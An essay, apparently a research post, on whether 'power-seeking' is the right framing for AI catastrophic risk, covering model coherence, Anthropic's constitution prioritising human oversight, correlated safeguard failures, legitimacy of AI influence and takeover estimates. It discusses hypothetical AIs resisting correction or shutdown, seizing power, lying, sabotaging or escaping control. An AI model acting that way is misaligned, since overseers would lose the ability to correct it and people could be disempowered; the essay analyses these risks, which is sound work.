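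Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference. But his reply doesn't refute Amodei's other point, because a model may care about how it does something as well as about the result. In an online discussion of the essay, one participant argued that even if someone built a capable AI that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did. Another replied that a programming AI could work out that taking over the world would help it finish its code, but its training might still have shaped it to think about code, not world domination, when someone asks for code. The second participant accepted that power-seeking AIs might be stronger, but considered people's incentive to build them a separate argument.

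Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about whether AI will become more single-minded as it improves. *The Hot Mess of AI* gives some evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction, since larger models weren't consistently more coherent when they failed. But it tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and Mowshowitz is talking about far more capable systems. Amodei writes that models become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable. This is compatible with the paper's results, because a model can complete longer tasks while a growing share of its remaining failures is random.

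### Two forms of insurance

If a model's character can go wrong in so many ways, developers can't prepare for each one separately. Anthropic responds to this problem in its 2026 constitution for Claude, its AI model, by asking Claude both to have good values and not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. During the current period of AI development, not undermining oversight generally takes priority if the two conflict.

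The constitution's reason is that training is imperfect, so a version of Claude could end up with flawed values without anyone noticing, including Claude. If it still accepts correction, people can find the flaw later and fix it. An AI that resisted correction whenever it felt sure it was right would be safe only if its values were good, and nobody can yet verify that.

Good values also matter in case Claude's commitment to oversight fails. Anthropic hopes that Claude would then still treat people decently. Under that commitment, Claude may still object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't resist oversight by lying, sabotage or escape.

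Good values and respect for oversight are separate safeguards, the first drawn from the wrong-values account and the second from the power-seeking account. Having both helps less if they tend to fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has a 10% chance of instilling flawed values and a 10% chance of failing to instill respect for oversight. If the failures are independent, both happen 1% of the time. But the same training process produces both traits, so the failures may be correlated. If half of the models with flawed values also lack respect for oversight, both safeguards fail 5% of the time.

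The constitution acknowledges that the arrangement also has a drawback, because Claude is supposed to accept correction even when resisting would be the right thing to do. The document describes what Anthropic wants from Claude, so it isn't evidence that training has achieved this.

### When is power legitimate?

The power-seeking framing leaves out which kinds of influence an AI should be allowed to have. An AI gains power when it wins customers for its company, or when a hospital trusts it with more decisions each year, and it has done nothing wrong in either case. Christiano told readers of *What failure looks like* that he preferred the word "influence" partly because it was less likely to start a debate about "what is power anyway", but changing the word leaves the same question open.

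Carlsmith's test is whether the designers intended the AI to gain the power. This works well for the electrical grid but gives odd results when the designers are the problem. If a general builds an AI to carry out a coup and it succeeds, the AI has gained exactly the power its designer intended. Carlsmith would call this misuse, and he can reasonably study it separately. But someone who wants a rule about what AI systems should never do would probably want to forbid both the coup and the escape from the grid's engineers.

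A rule that forbids a coup has to specify who may authorize what. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognized as fair or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. Someone has to get these political values right, because an AI that applied them badly could help a tyrant or obstruct an elected government.

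People also disagree about how much a fair process matters. The researcher who puts the risk of takeover at around 40% counts AIs' gains as a takeover only if people could reasonably call them mostly illegitimate, so he wouldn't count AIs ending up with nearly everything through honest trade. A critic replied that much more capable AIs could manipulate any such standard, and that we should ask how much of the future humans end up with. By that test, gradual disempowerment would be a disaster even if every step were legal.

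Still, this is a smaller problem than the one Yudkowsky described. People who disagree about boredom, happiness or the value of future generations can often agree that nobody should take power by fraud. A standard of legitimacy only has to describe acceptable ways of choosing a future, not which future is good. But the power-seeking framing still depends on such a standard, so it can't avoid questions about values altogether.

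### A narrower use of the idea

I don't think these gaps call for a new organizing notion. The obvious candidate, loss of human influence, covers takeover, gradual disempowerment and Christiano's story about measurement, but these dangers need different remedies even though they share that result. Testing a model for signs that it would resist shutdown is useful against takeover, but it won't keep a government listening to citizens whose taxes it no longer needs. Even a notion this broad would leave out a sudden accident caused by an erratic AI.

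It would be better to use "power-seeking" only for the route to catastrophe that Carlsmith defined. For that route, the framing explains why the danger would be hard to reverse and what developers should test for. It becomes misleading when people use it to mean catastrophic risk from AI in general. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, covers only this route, so estimating the total risk requires estimating the other routes too.
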